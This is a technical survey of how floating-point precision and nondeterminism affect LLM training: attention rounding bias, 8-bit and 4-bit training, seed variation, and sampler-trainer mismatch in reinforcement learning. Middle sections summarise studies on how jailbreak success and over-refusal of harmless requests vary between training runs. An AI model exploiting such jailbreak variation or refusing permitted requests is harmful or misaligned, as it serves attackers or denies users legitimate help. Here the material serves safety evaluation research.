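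The bias comes from how attention computes its weights. For each token, the kernel subtracts the largest score from all the scores so that the exponentials cannot overflow, and it divides by the sum of the exponentials only at the end. Until then, the token with the largest score has a weight of exactly $e^0 = 1$. If two tokens tie for the largest score, both have a weight of 1, and the kernel adds their values without scaling them.

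Suppose both values lie between −2 and −4, where BF16 numbers are 1/64 apart. Their sum lies between −4 and −8, where BF16 numbers are 1/32 apart, so it is either a BF16 number or exactly halfway between two. The rule for ties would round halfway sums up about as often as down. But the total also includes small terms from many other tokens, and in the affected parts of the model most of these were negative too. When the sum was halfway, they pushed the total just past the midpoint, so it rounded to the more negative number. In one of Qiu and Yao's examples, −4.70399 became −4.71875. When the sum is a BF16 number, rounding removes the small terms and the error is positive, but it is usually much smaller, so the output is too negative on average.

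The backward pass multiplies this output $O$ by its gradient and adds up the products for each token $t$, giving a number $\delta_t$. In the affected parts the gradient was also mostly negative, so the errors made $\delta_t$ too large. For the weights $W$ that produce the queries, the resulting error in the gradient is approximately

$$\nabla W_{\text{exact}} - \nabla W_{\text{BF16}} \approx \alpha \, R \sum_t \big(\delta_t^{\text{BF16}} - \delta_t^{\text{exact}}\big)$$

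where $\alpha$ is a constant and $R$ is a matrix that was nearly the same for different tokens and training steps. Because the sum stayed positive and $R$ hardly changed, the errors kept pushing the weights the same way until the loss exploded.

Qiu and Yao's fix relies on the fact that subtracting the same constant from every score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. When several scores tie for the maximum, it subtracts twice the maximum if the maximum is positive and zero if it is negative. Every weight is then below 1, and the rounding errors are no longer biased. With this change, the small GPT-2 trained stably for 600,000 steps, and a larger GPT-2 for 100,000.

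The experiments covered only GPT-2, but the findings held on both NVIDIA and Huawei chips. Newer models may be less vulnerable because many normalize queries and keys, which Qiu and Yao think prevents the errors from lining up. Their result still matters for other models because it shows that a rounding error in one product in one layer can ruin a whole run.

### Training in 8 bits

Developers who train very large models in FP8 usually keep sensitive parts of the computation in higher precision. In *Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats*, Su, Kwun and colleagues (2025) tested training with fewer precautions. They trained nearly 1,000 language models, with 20 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on 300 million to 35 billion tokens. Most runs used 8-bit or 6-bit microscaling formats, in which each block of values shares one scale, as in the 4-bit formats.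 They emulated the low-precision arithmetic in software. All the BF16 runs converged, but some low-precision runs, mostly those with larger models and longer training, diverged and never recovered.

One cause was the shared scale, which must be a power of two. Normalization layers multiply activations by learned weights that are often close together, such as 0.897, 0.896, 0.884, 0.885 and 0.904. The format's rule gives a block with these weights a scale of 1/512, and dividing the weights by it gives numbers from about 452 to 463. The largest number in E4M3 is 448, so all five become 448, which converts back to 0.875, smaller than any of the original weights.

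Su and colleagues compared low-precision gradients with exact ones in a small test network. The two gradually drifted apart, and training tended to diverge once the error was about twice as large as the exact gradient. In one run that diverged around step 5,090, switching to FP32 at step 4,500 prevented the divergence, but switching at step 5,080 only delayed it. Keeping just the normalization weights in high precision also only delayed it, so low precision in those weights can't have been the sole cause.

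Keeping activations in BF16 or using low precision only in the forward pass stabilized the language models. With E4M3 weights and BF16 activations, models of 160 to 540 million parameters reached a final loss within 0.002 of the loss from full BF16 training.

### Training in 4 bits

A 4-bit number has only one mantissa bit, so rounding bias is a bigger problem. For example, 2.3 falls between the 4-bit values 2 and 3, and ordinary rounding always gives 2. Stochastic rounding gives 2 with 70 percent probability and 3 with 30 percent, so the average is still 2.3. Each result is noisier, but the errors tend to cancel over many steps.

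In *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* (2025), NVIDIA trained in its own 4-bit format, NVFP4, using stochastic rounding of gradients and three other measures. It kept about 15 percent of the layers in higher precision, mostly at the end of the network. It scaled weights in square blocks so that the forward and backward passes would use the same rounded weights. Before computing weight gradients, it applied a random Hadamard transform, which mixes neighbouring numbers to spread out unusually large ones. The master weights stayed in FP32.

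With these measures, a model with 12 billion parameters trained stably on 10 trillion tokens. It scored 62.58 percent on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 62.62 percent for an FP8 version. On programming tests, it averaged 56.7, compared with 59.5 for the FP8 version.

Agrusa, Panferov and colleagues (2026) improved the recipe in *What Matters for NVFP4 Training?*, mainly with a less noisy way to keep gradients unbiased. But when they put every layer of an 8-billion-parameter model into 4 bits, training diverged after 300 billion tokens. They also found that short tests did not reliably identify the best recipe, because the ranking did not settle until well past 150 billion tokens.

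The table gives the relative difference in loss between 4-bit training and a higher-precision baseline. MXFP4 is the industry-standard 4-bit format, whose scales must be powers of two.

| Source | Parameters | Tokens | Format | Baseline | Loss gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 12 billion | 10 trillion | NVFP4 | FP8 | under 1%, then just above 1.5% at the end |
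| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4 | BF16 | about 1.5% |
| *Pretraining Large Language Models with NVFP4* | 8 billion | 1 trillion | MXFP4 | BF16 | about 2.5% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 8 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4, improved | BF16 | under 1.2% |
| Agrusa and colleagues | 30 billion | 1 trillion | NVFP4, improved | BF16 | under 0.81% |
| *Nemotron 3 Ultra* | 550 billion | 20 trillion | NVFP4 | short BF16 continuations | under 0.4% on average |

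The figure for Nemotron 3 Ultra is not directly comparable with the others because its BF16 baseline was also trained mostly in 4 bits. To create the baseline, NVIDIA switched the 550-billion-parameter 4-bit model to BF16 at three points and trained each branch on another 74 billion tokens.

Nemotron 3 Ultra diverged a second time at around 16 trillion tokens, and NVIDIA could not find the cause. Switching everything to BF16 did not help, so 4-bit rounding at that stage was probably not the cause. Lowering the learning rate earlier avoided the problem, and NVIDIA ended the run at 20 trillion tokens.

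A smaller loss gap does not necessarily mean a better model. NVIDIA switched a sibling model, *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), from 4-bit to 8-bit training after 19 trillion tokens. The loss improved, but scores on other tests did not.

It is also unclear how well these recipes transfer. NVIDIA found stochastic rounding essential for its models, which combine attention and Mamba layers. *Pretraining large language models with MXFP4 on Native FP4 Hardware* (2026) used the more conventional Llama 3.1 8B and found that only a fixed Hadamard transform, with no randomness, restored stability. It concluded that a 4-bit recipe may not carry over to other models or to fine-tuning. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) found, however, that supervised fine-tuning in NVFP4 gave results comparable to BF16 on competition maths. All these comparisons cover loss and capability, not whether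 a model trained in 4 bits refuses the same requests as one trained in BF16.

### Why the same seed can give different models

A seed fixes the random choices in training, such as the initial weights and the order of the data, but not the order in which a GPU adds numbers.

The main source of variation on a single GPU is the kernel that computes gradients for attention. Qiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) explain in *DASH* that FlashAttention gives each GPU core a block of keys and values. A core can add up the gradients for its own block, but each query's gradient needs contributions from many cores. By default, the cores combine these contributions with atomic adds, so the order of addition changes from run to run.

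FlashAttention-3 has a deterministic mode in which the cores wait to add their results in a fixed order. This lowers the speed of the attention backward pass by up to 37.9 percent, though the slowdown for training as a whole is smaller. Qiang and colleagues rearranged the work so that cores spend less time waiting, which made the deterministic version up to 1.28 times as fast. *FoldAttention* (2026) reports a slowdown of up to 25 percent in the newer FlashAttention-4. Most other operations can be made deterministic with little loss of speed, since training batches are usually large enough to keep every core busy without splitting sums. When several GPUs share the training, the all-reduce that adds up their gradients can also change the order of addition, as all-reduce does in inference.

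A single nondeterministic operation can make every training run produce different weights. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility* (2024) describes training a small neural network 1,000 times with a single operation that added numbers in a varying order. No two runs produced the same weights. Using a deterministic version of that operation increased the training time from 0.18 to 0.48 seconds.

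The differences start in the last few bits but can grow at every step, because each gradient depends on the weights that earlier updates produced. For plain gradient descent on the same data, a small difference $d_t$ between the weights of two runs changes approximately as

$$d_{t+1} \approx (I - \eta H_t)\, d_t$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix, $\eta$ is the learning rate and $H_t$ describes the curvature of the loss. The difference shrinks in directions where the loss curves gently upward and grows where it curves downward. If it grew by 1 percent per step, it would become ten million times larger in about 1,600 steps. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) cites *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021), in which changing a single bit in the initial weights led to a very different final model.

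Training runs that end with different weights can still reach nearly the same loss. Agrusa and colleagues trained two models three times each with the original NVFP4 recipe, and for each model the final training losses were within about 0.06 percent of one another. But MMLU-Pro scores differed by roughly 3 points between the best and worst runs, and the spread on programming tests was around 6 percent of the score. Variation of that size could account for the gap of about 5 percent on programming between NVIDIA's 12-billion-parameter FP8 and NVFP4 models.

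### Which jailbreaks work after a repeated pretraining run

The clearest evidence that same-seed variation affects safety comes from Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They took a published model with 1 billion parameters and repeated its pretraining twice, with the same 100 billion tokens, the same seed and bit-identical initial weights. They then ran the same safety training on each of the three models several times, with the examples in different orders. Each resulting model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which wrap a harmful request in text designed to get around refusals. They collected 20 responses per prompt so that they could estimate how often each prompt succeeded and correlate these rates between models.

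| What two models shared | Correlation of success rates |
|---|---|
| The same pretrained model | 0.985 |
| The same pretraining seed, in separate runs | 0.844 |
| The same pretraining data, with different seeds | 0.814 |

Models trained with the same seed and data were only slightly more alike than models that shared only the data. The original run used different hardware and software from the repeats, but that explains little of the variation between same-seed runs, because the two repeats used the same hardware and software and their correlation was still only 0.851. Small numerical differences therefore changed which jailbreaks worked almost as much as a new seed did.

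This result comes from three runs of one small model, and the automatic judge missed many refusals. However, the authors' own labels for models with different seeds confirmed that separate pretraining runs differ. Jailbreaks found on a model from one training run may therefore not work on a model from a repeat run, even with the same seed.

### How much safety scores vary after fine-tuning

Safety scores vary between fine-tuning runs, even though fine-tuning is much shorter than pretraining and starts from a shared model, which leaves runs less room to diverge. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B on two harmless instruction datasets, five times each with different seeds, and counted how many of 440 unsafe requests each model fulfilled. In the most extreme case, Llama fulfilled 73 percent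 with one seed and 82 percent with another after four passes through one dataset.

Part of that nine-point gap comes from randomness in sampling the models' responses. With 440 prompts, sampling alone would typically spread five scores over about 5 points or less. The seed probably accounts for much of the rest, though Fraser and colleagues chose this case because it had the largest gap. Fine-tuning made the model substantially more harmful than the base model in every setting they tested, so the seed changed only the size of the increase.

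Other experiments found smaller differences. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning* (2026), the success rate of attacks on Mistral and Llama models had a standard deviation of 0.5 to 2.5 points across three seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) compared two seeds for Qwen3-8B. The share of unsafe responses differed by at most 2.3 points, but the share of harmless requests the model refused differed by up to 8 points.

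These shifts are compatible with the correlation of 0.985 that Chang and colleagues found between models that shared a pretraining run and differed only in the seed for safety training. Correlation measures whether the same prompts are the most effective, so it stays high if every prompt becomes slightly more effective. The order of examples in safety training had little effect on which jailbreaks worked best, but accounted for about 19 percent of the variation between models in how often jailbreaks succeeded overall.

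A change of two or three points after a single fine-tuning run is therefore weak evidence of a real effect. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that the choice of benchmark and judge can change the conclusion about how fine-tuning affected safety. All these fine-tuning experiments used different seeds, so they can't separate the variation caused by rounding from that caused by a different order of examples.

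### The missing evidence on reinforcement learning

No published study appears to have repeated an RL run and compared the safety of the resulting models. Chang and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning and a method that learns from fixed pairs of responses, but left out the RL stages of the recipe they followed.

The closest evidence concerns other behaviour, and it is mixed. In *MLToolBench* (2026), three RL runs of a 35-billion-parameter model with different seeds solved 48.0, 46.8 and 48.8 percent of machine learning development tasks. *Why2Speak* (2026) also used three seeds, and measured how far a model's actions depended on its stated reasoning. When the model was rewarded only for accuracy, the measured effects were +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, so different single runs could have supported opposite conclusions.

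RL runs can also diverge in a way that supervised fine-tuning runs cannot, because the model generates its own training data. A token changed by rounding can lead to a different rollout and reward, which then change the next update. Refusals may vary between runs even when task scores are stable, especially if the reward does not measure refusals.

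## How sampler and trainer disagree in RL, and why training collapses

For some tokens, the sampler and the trainer compute nearly opposite probabilities. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Your Efficient RL Framework Secretly Brings You Off-Policy RL Training*, loaded the same Qwen2.5-32B weights into vLLM (the sampler) and FSDP (the trainer) and found tokens with a probability of about 1 in vLLM and about 0 in FSDP. Later experiments showed that this disagreement alone can make training collapse. Researchers still dispute what makes it grow and how much of it comes from the number format.

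### The per-token gap

The per-token gap compares the two probabilities of one sampled token. For a token $y_t$ that follows the prompt $x$ and the earlier tokens $y_{<t}$, it is

$$\delta_t = \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log \mu(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

where $\pi$ is the trainer's probability, $\mu$ is the sampler's, and the logarithm is natural. A gap of 0.01 means that the trainer's probability is about 1 percent higher, and a gap of −0.69 means that it is half as high. If the sampler computes 0.999 and the trainer 0.001, the gap is about −6.9.

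Most gaps between sampler and trainer are tiny, but a few are large. In *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference*, Zhong, Ling and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B and found that the average gap in each batch was small, but the largest gaps came close to 1. They also followed one greedy response from Qwen3-8B to a competition maths problem, with the same BF16 weights in the sampler and the trainer. After "The problem states", the sampler chose "that", while the trainer's most probable token, at 56 percent, was a colon with a line break.

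*On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists mistakes in the data the sampler passes on as another source of these gaps, besides rounding. The sampler may report different probabilities from the ones it used to draw the tokens, which was a known problem with vLLM when Yao and colleagues made their measurements. It may also send finished text that the trainer then splits into different tokens. Developers can fix both problems by recording the actual sampling probabilities and sending token IDs instead of text. The numerical discrepancy between the programs remains, as does any policy lag, which arises when the sampler still holds older weights.

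### How small gaps add up

A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the gap for the whole response is the sum of the per-token gaps:

$$\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\mu(y \mid x)} = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \delta_t$$

If the per-token gaps in log-probability are independent, average zero and have a standard deviation of 0.01, their sum over $T$ tokens has a standard deviation of $0.01\sqrt{T}$. Over 100 tokens that is 0.1, so the sampler's and trainer's probabilities for the response typically differ by about 10 percent. Over 10,000 tokens it is 1, or a factor of 2.7. If every gap were +0.01 instead, the sum would be 1 over 100 tokens and 100 over 10,000.

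In practice the average gap is slightly negative because the tokens come from the sampler, so tokens to which it gives a higher probability than the trainer does appear more often. For small, bell-shaped gaps with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average is about $-\sigma^2/2$. With $\sigma = 0.01$, this is −0.00005 per token, or −0.5 over 10,000 tokens, but the gap grows quickly with coarser formats. When Li and colleagues ran the sampler in FP8, they measured a discrepancy of about 0.02 per token and a total of 8.9 in long responses, which were capped at 377 tokens. Independent errors of 0.02 would typically add up to about 0.4, so this total must come mostly from a consistent bias.

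Qi and colleagues measured how response length affects the gap between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities in BF16 and FP16. They used a 1.5-billion-parameter model to sample 32 responses to each question in two sets of competition maths problems, then recomputed the probabilities in a training engine. The gap for whole responses grew with their length in BF16 and was about 24 times smaller in FP16.

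### Why expert routing makes large gaps common

Large gaps are much more common in mixture-of-experts models. In *Rethinking Training–Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) compared one such model, Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B, with Qwen1.5-14B, a dense model that uses all its weights for every token. They loaded each model in BF16 into both vLLM and a general-purpose library, then checked how much the two libraries' log-probabilities differed for the leading candidate tokens at 6,000 positions.

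| Difference in log-probability | Dense model | Mixture-of-experts model |
|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | 0.079 | 0.336 |
| Share larger than 0.5 | 0.003% | 9.87% |
| Share larger than 1 | 0.0001% | 1.52% |
| Largest | 1.00 | 10.47 |

The differences in the dense model look like ordinary rounding error. In the mixture-of-experts model, most differences are also close to zero, but the distribution has a heavy tail, so extreme values are far more common than you would expect from the typical ones.

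The tail exists largely because rounding can change which experts process a token, as it also can when the batch changes. This model uses four experts per token in each of its 24 layers, and a different choice in one layer affects all later ones. On average, the two programs chose different sets of experts for a token in 3.7 of the 24 layers, and they agreed in every layer for only 8 percent of tokens. The standard deviation of the differences was 0.24 for those tokens and 0.46 for tokens where the programs disagreed in seven or more layers.

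Even when the sampler and trainer fully agreed on a token's routing, the differences were about three times as large as in the dense model. Different routing for earlier tokens may explain this, because later tokens attend to them. Yu and colleagues could not test this explanation because the two programs agreed on all earlier routing for only 0.25 percent of tokens. They concluded that routing greatly amplifies the extreme differences but is not their only source. Extreme differences also occur in dense models. Yao and colleagues found them in one, and in Qi and colleagues' dense model, the largest initial differences between the sampler's and trainer's probabilities were close to 1.

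How much a disagreement matters also depends on how certain the model is. Yu and colleagues express it as a shift in log-odds, $\varepsilon_t = \log\frac{\pi_t}{1-\pi_t} - \log\frac{\mu_t}{1-\mu_t}$, where $\pi_t$ and $\mu_t$ are the two probabilities of the sampled token. Rearranging gives

$$\frac{\pi_t}{\mu_t} = \pi_t + (1-\pi_t)\,e^{\varepsilon_t}$$

If $\varepsilon_t$ is 1 and the trainer's probability is 0.5, the ratio is 1.86. At a probability of 0.99, the same shift gives a ratio of 1.017. The typical size of $\varepsilon_t$ hardly depended on the model's certainty, so numerical disagreement produces the largest gaps where the model is unsure.

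### A biased gradient

Because the responses come from the sampler and not from the trainer's own distribution, the trainer computes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot \mid x,\theta)}\big[\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x,\theta) \,\big]$$

Subtracting the correct gradient, which averages over responses from $\pi$, leaves the bias:

$$\sum_y \big(\mu(y \mid x,\theta) - \pi(y \mid x,\theta)\big)\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y \mid x,\theta)$$

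Suppose a response is a single token, A or B, and both earn a reward of 1. The trainer gives each a probability of 50 percent. Neither is better, so the correct gradient is zero. A sample of A contributes +0.5 to the gradient for A's logit and a sample of B contributes −0.5, so the contributions cancel if A and B are drawn equally often. If rounding makes the sampler draw A 55 percent of the time, the average is 0.55 × 0.5 − 0.45 × 0.5 = 0.05, and the update makes A more likely. If both rewards were −1, the update would make A less likely.

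The same thing happens at every token of a longer response. For a given text so far, let $A$ be the advantage, meaning the reward minus the baseline, and $s = \nabla_\theta \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ the direction that makes the next token more likely. Li and colleagues, following Marek and Ryabinin's *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026), split the average update into two parts:

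$$\mathbb{E}_\mu[A\,s] = \mathbb{E}_\mu[A]\;\mathbb{E}_\mu[s] + \operatorname{Cov}_\mu(A, s)$$

The covariance reflects which tokens lead to better results. The first part, called the drift, would be zero if the tokens came from the trainer's distribution, because $\mathbb{E}_\pi[s] = 0$. When the tokens come from the sampler, the drift pulls the trainer towards the sampler's probabilities if the expected advantage is positive and pushes the trainer away from them if the advantage is negative. Subtracting the average reward for each prompt does not remove the drift, because the expected advantage is still positive for a response that is halfway to a correct answer and negative for one that has already gone wrong, even if the advantages cancel over all responses to the prompt.

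Longer responses can make the bias much worse. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, proved an upper limit on it for rewards of 0 or 1:

$$\lVert g_{\text{actual}} - g_{\text{correct}} \rVert \le 2B\Delta\, T^2$$

$\Delta$ bounds the difference between the two next-token distributions, $B$ bounds the size of $s$, and $T$ is the length of the response. One factor of $T$ appears because each token adds its own error. The other appears because the text before each token also comes from the wrong distribution, and that difference grows along the response. Tripling the response length therefore makes the bound nine times as large. The actual bias may grow more slowly, because errors in different directions can cancel.

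### The deployment gap

Correcting the gradient leaves another problem, which Qi and colleagues call the deployment gap. The trainer looks for weights that earn the highest reward under its own arithmetic. Users usually get responses from an inference engine, and the best weights there may be different:

$$\arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \mu(\cdot\mid x,\theta)}[R(x,y)] \;\neq\; \arg\max_\theta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x,\theta)}[R(x,y)]$$

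The inequality describes an outcome that is possible but not certain. *Reformulate LLM Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Training under Black-box Discrepancy* (2026) argues on these grounds that RL should aim for good performance in the inference engine, since the model runs there in production.

The size of the deployment gap is hard to measure. Qi and colleagues cite a BF16 run with a corrected gradient, which reached 95 percent accuracy on its training problems and 34 percent on AIME 2024, a maths competition. Their FP16 run reached 99 and 39 percent. But they acknowledge that the correction also made learning slower and noisier, so the deployment gap may account for only part of the difference. When they changed only the number format in which a finished model generated its answers, scores moved by up to 2.5 points, and no format scored consistently higher. Scoring the same RL-trained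 weights in both programs would isolate the gap.

The deployment gap could affect refusals as well as maths scores. If a model learns to refuse a request by only a narrow margin under the trainer's arithmetic, it might still comply when run on the inference engine. Researchers have studied this mismatch mainly on maths problems and number puzzles, and have largely not measured its effect on refusals.

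### Training with the gap removed

Zhong and colleagues tested whether numerical discrepancy alone can make training collapse. They built VeXact, a sampler that uses the same model code and kernels as the FSDP trainer. The kernels are batch-invariant, so VeXact's token probabilities match the trainer's bit for bit. They then trained models using either VeXact or vLLM as the sampler, leaving the rest of the set-up unchanged.

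The first comparison used REINFORCE with one update per batch of responses, so the sampler always held the current weights, which ruled out policy lag. With the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, the vLLM run improved at first and then declined after step 280. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its AIME 2024 score fell from 0.293 to 0.067. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 0.534. Training was also more stable with VeXact for Qwen3-1.7B, a dense model, so the effect does not require expert routing.

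The second comparison used GRPO, a common RL algorithm that takes several gradient steps on each batch. After the first step, the policy differs from the one that generated the responses. GRPO therefore multiplies each token's advantage by a ratio:

$$r_t = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}, \theta)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

It also clips the ratio, so that a token stops affecting the update once its probability has moved too far in the intended direction. The trainer can either recalculate the old probability $\pi_{\text{old}}$ from the old weights, which is called recomputation, or use the value that the sampler recorded, which is called bypass.

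Zhong and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with four updates per batch. With VeXact, recomputation and bypass are identical, and the training reward stayed around 0.93. With vLLM and recomputation, the reward fell from 0.87 to about 0.40 over the first 650 steps, partly recovered, and then collapsed to almost zero soon after step 1,610. With vLLM and bypass, it fell to about 0.4 and did not collapse further. Training with VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds, a small Llama model and a different set of maths problems, so chance is an unlikely explanation, although the mixture-of-experts comparison used only one seed.

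Recomputation fails because it treats the sampler's tokens as if the trainer had generated them. Before the first update on a batch, every ratio is exactly 1, however much the sampler and trainer disagree about a token's probability. Zhong and colleagues found that this skewed the updates according to the sign of the advantage, and that the effect was larger for tokens with negative advantages.

Bypass uses the right probabilities for the sampler, but it still computes the gradient from the trainer's probabilities. Zhong and colleagues suspected that some updates improved the trainer's version of the model but not the sampler's. To test this, they recomputed the probabilities of earlier responses after each of the first ten steps of training on school maths. A token's probability should rise if its advantage is positive and fall if it is negative, but 17.3 percent of tokens moved the wrong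 way, compared with none when using VeXact.

The 17.3 percent figure counts tokens regardless of how far their probabilities moved, so it does not measure how much learning was lost. The perfect result with VeXact is surprising even for exact arithmetic, because all tokens share the same weights and an update that raises one token's probability can lower another's. The difference between the two samplers supports Zhong and colleagues' explanation, but the full training runs are stronger evidence of harm.

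### Why average divergence gave no early warning

Developers often monitor RL with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. They estimate it from the ratios of the sampled tokens, for example by averaging $-\log r_t$ or $r_t - 1 - \log r_t$. In the run with recomputation, both estimates stayed nearly flat for the first 700 steps, while the reward fell by more than half.

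The estimates did not reveal the problem because both probabilities in the ratio came from the trainer. They measured only how far the trainer had moved since the start of the batch, which was no further than usual, and not how much it disagreed with the sampler. Positive and negative values of $-\log r_t$ can also cancel in the average. With bypass, which took the old probability from the sampler, both estimates rose noticeably.

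Comparing the trainer with the sampler directly is more informative, but it may not give much warning. Qi and colleagues saw the mismatch grow before every collapse and suggested it as an early signal. In *Beyond Precision*, however, the mismatch rose at around step 300, just as test accuracy collapsed. Average response length had already risen at around step 100, from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000.

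Policy lag can hide a collapse in another way. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B with a partial correction and a sampler that kept its original weights. Two of three runs ended less accurate than the untrained model, with answers of only about 26 tokens. KL divergence on the old sampler's text stayed within the normal range because that text did not include the situations in which the new policy had gone wrong. The collapses were visible in the trainer's own responses, where about 90 percent of the divergence from the original model came from tokens to which that model had given a probability below 0.001, compared with at most 14 percent before.

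### Separating numerical discrepancy from policy lag

When the sampler holds older weights, its disagreement with the trainer has two parts. Li and colleagues separate them with one extra calculation, in which the trainer computes each token's probability using the sampler's weights $\theta_{\text{old}}$:

$$\delta_t = \underbrace{\log \pi_{\theta}(y_t) - \log \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}_{\text{policy lag}} + \underbrace{\log \pi_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t) - \log \mu_{\theta_{\text{old}}}(y_t)}_{\text{numerical discrepancy}}$$

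The numerical discrepancy is the difference between the sampler's and the trainer's log-probabilities for a token when both use the same weights. The policy lag is the change in the trainer's log-probability after its weights are updated. Suppose the sampler gives a token a probability of 50 percent, and the trainer gives it 48 percent with the same old weights and 60 percent with its current ones. The numerical discrepancy is $\log(0.48/0.50) = -0.04$ and the policy lag is $\log(0.60/0.48) = 0.22$. They add up to the total gap between sampler and trainer, $\log(0.60/0.50) = 0.18$.

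Li and colleagues used the split to see how each part changes during training. They trained Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B on Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to reach a target. They repeated each set-up three times, with 40 steps per run. They created a large numerical discrepancy by running the sampler in FP8, and policy lag by leaving the sampler's weights unchanged for the whole run.

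The table shows the results for Qwen3-0.6B without correction. The last column gives the difference between each trained model and an ordinary on-policy one, where 1 is the typical difference between two separate on-policy runs.

| Sampler | Final accuracy | Deviation from on-policy training |
|---|---|---|
| BF16, current weights | 46.5% | 1.0 |
| FP8, current weights | 26.4% | 12.7 |
| BF16, old weights | 0.2% | 345 |
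| FP8, old weights | 0.2% | 107 |

The untrained model solved 8.2 percent of the puzzles. FP8 sampling therefore slowed learning, while old weights destroyed the ability the model already had.

The numerical discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token throughout, but the policy lag grew about a hundredfold. Li and colleagues attribute this growth to a feedback loop. The lag biases the next update, which moves the trainer further from the sampler and increases the lag again. If $\Delta_k$ is the difference between the trainer's and the sampler's weights after $k$ steps, then approximately

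$$\Delta_{k+1} \approx (I - \eta M)\,\Delta_k + \eta\, g_k$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $g_k$ is the correct gradient, and $M$ describes how the difference in weights biases the update. As with the difference between two repeated training runs, the effect shrinks in some directions and grows in others. It resets to zero when the sampler receives new weights.

A constant bias would add the same amount of extra movement at every step, while a feedback loop would add more with each step. To tell them apart, Li and colleagues compared a correction that breaks the loop with one that does not. Without the loop-breaking correction, the extra movement grew faster than linearly at both learning rates they tried.

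A constant discrepancy between sampler and trainer can still do cumulative harm. With FP8 sampling, the deviation from on-policy training grew from 1.6 after 20 steps to 12.7 after 40. When Li and colleagues subtracted the drift from each update, the deviation fell to 0.8 and accuracy returned to 46.5 percent, so the drift probably caused most of the damage.

Training can also fail when the sampler lags by only a few versions, which is more realistic than never updating it. In a test with Qwen3-1.7B, the sampler received new weights after every step, and its tokens came from weights that were 2.85 versions old on average. Uncorrected training still ended at zero accuracy, compared with 56.8 percent for on-policy training. A run with Qwen3-8B and a sampler that was never updated also ended at zero.

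### The dispute over causes

Qi and colleagues consider BF16 the root cause of the mismatch. Their main test uses 1,460 maths problems, each of which a 1.5-billion-parameter model could already solve in 20 to 80 percent of attempts, so training with a sound algorithm should eventually enable the model to solve nearly all of them. With BF16, accuracy under ordinary GRPO in the verl framework peaked at 73 percent and then declined. With FP16 in both sampler and trainer, training remained stable and accuracy reached almost 100 percent, whichever algorithm they used. They found the same advantage for FP16 in larger models, a mixture-of-experts model and a model based on Llama.

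One of their own results shows that BF16 in the trainer does not necessarily lead to collapse. When they kept BF16 in the trainer but ran the sampler in FP32, training was fully stable, although sampling took nearly three times as long. It isn't obvious why this was enough, because if both programs made independent rounding errors of the same size, removing the sampler's errors would shrink the typical gap by only about 30 percent.

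*Beyond Precision* challenges the focus on number formats. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 13,000 maths problems, and the run collapsed at around step 300. A run with FP16 collapsed similarly, but with a learning rate ten times lower, the mismatch between sampler and trainer stayed small in BF16. They concluded that the mismatch depends on how the optimizer moves the weights, and suggested that late in training the weights may enter a region where the model amplifies rounding errors.

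The paper's evidence for that explanation is indirect. The mismatch and the size of the gradient rose together, which doesn't show which caused the other. The paper defines mismatch as the sum of the gaps over a whole response, so longer responses can raise it even if the gap per token stays the same. A lower learning rate might also prevent a collapse unrelated to rounding. In the paper's analysis, cutting the rate to a tenth reduces progress and the direct effect of bias to about a tenth each, but reduces the penalty from noisy gradients to a hundredth, whatever the source of the noise.

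Li and colleagues' finding that numerical discrepancy stays constant seems to contradict both papers. Policy lag cannot explain the growth that the other two observed. Zhang and colleagues made one update per batch with a sampler that held the current weights, and Qi and colleagues compared the two programs at identical weights. But the experiments cover different stages of training:

| Source | Model sizes in the main tests | Length of run | Numerical discrepancy |
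|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | 1.5 billion | over 1,000 steps in some runs | grew before collapse |
| Zhang and colleagues | 4 and 8 billion | collapse at about step 300 (4 billion) | grew with the gradient |
| Li and colleagues | 0.6 and 1.7 billion | 40 steps | roughly constant |

Li and colleagues kept their runs short so they could take measurements before any collapse. Their result does not show that the discrepancy stays constant for hundreds of steps, or in large models with long responses. It may well stay constant early on and grow later.

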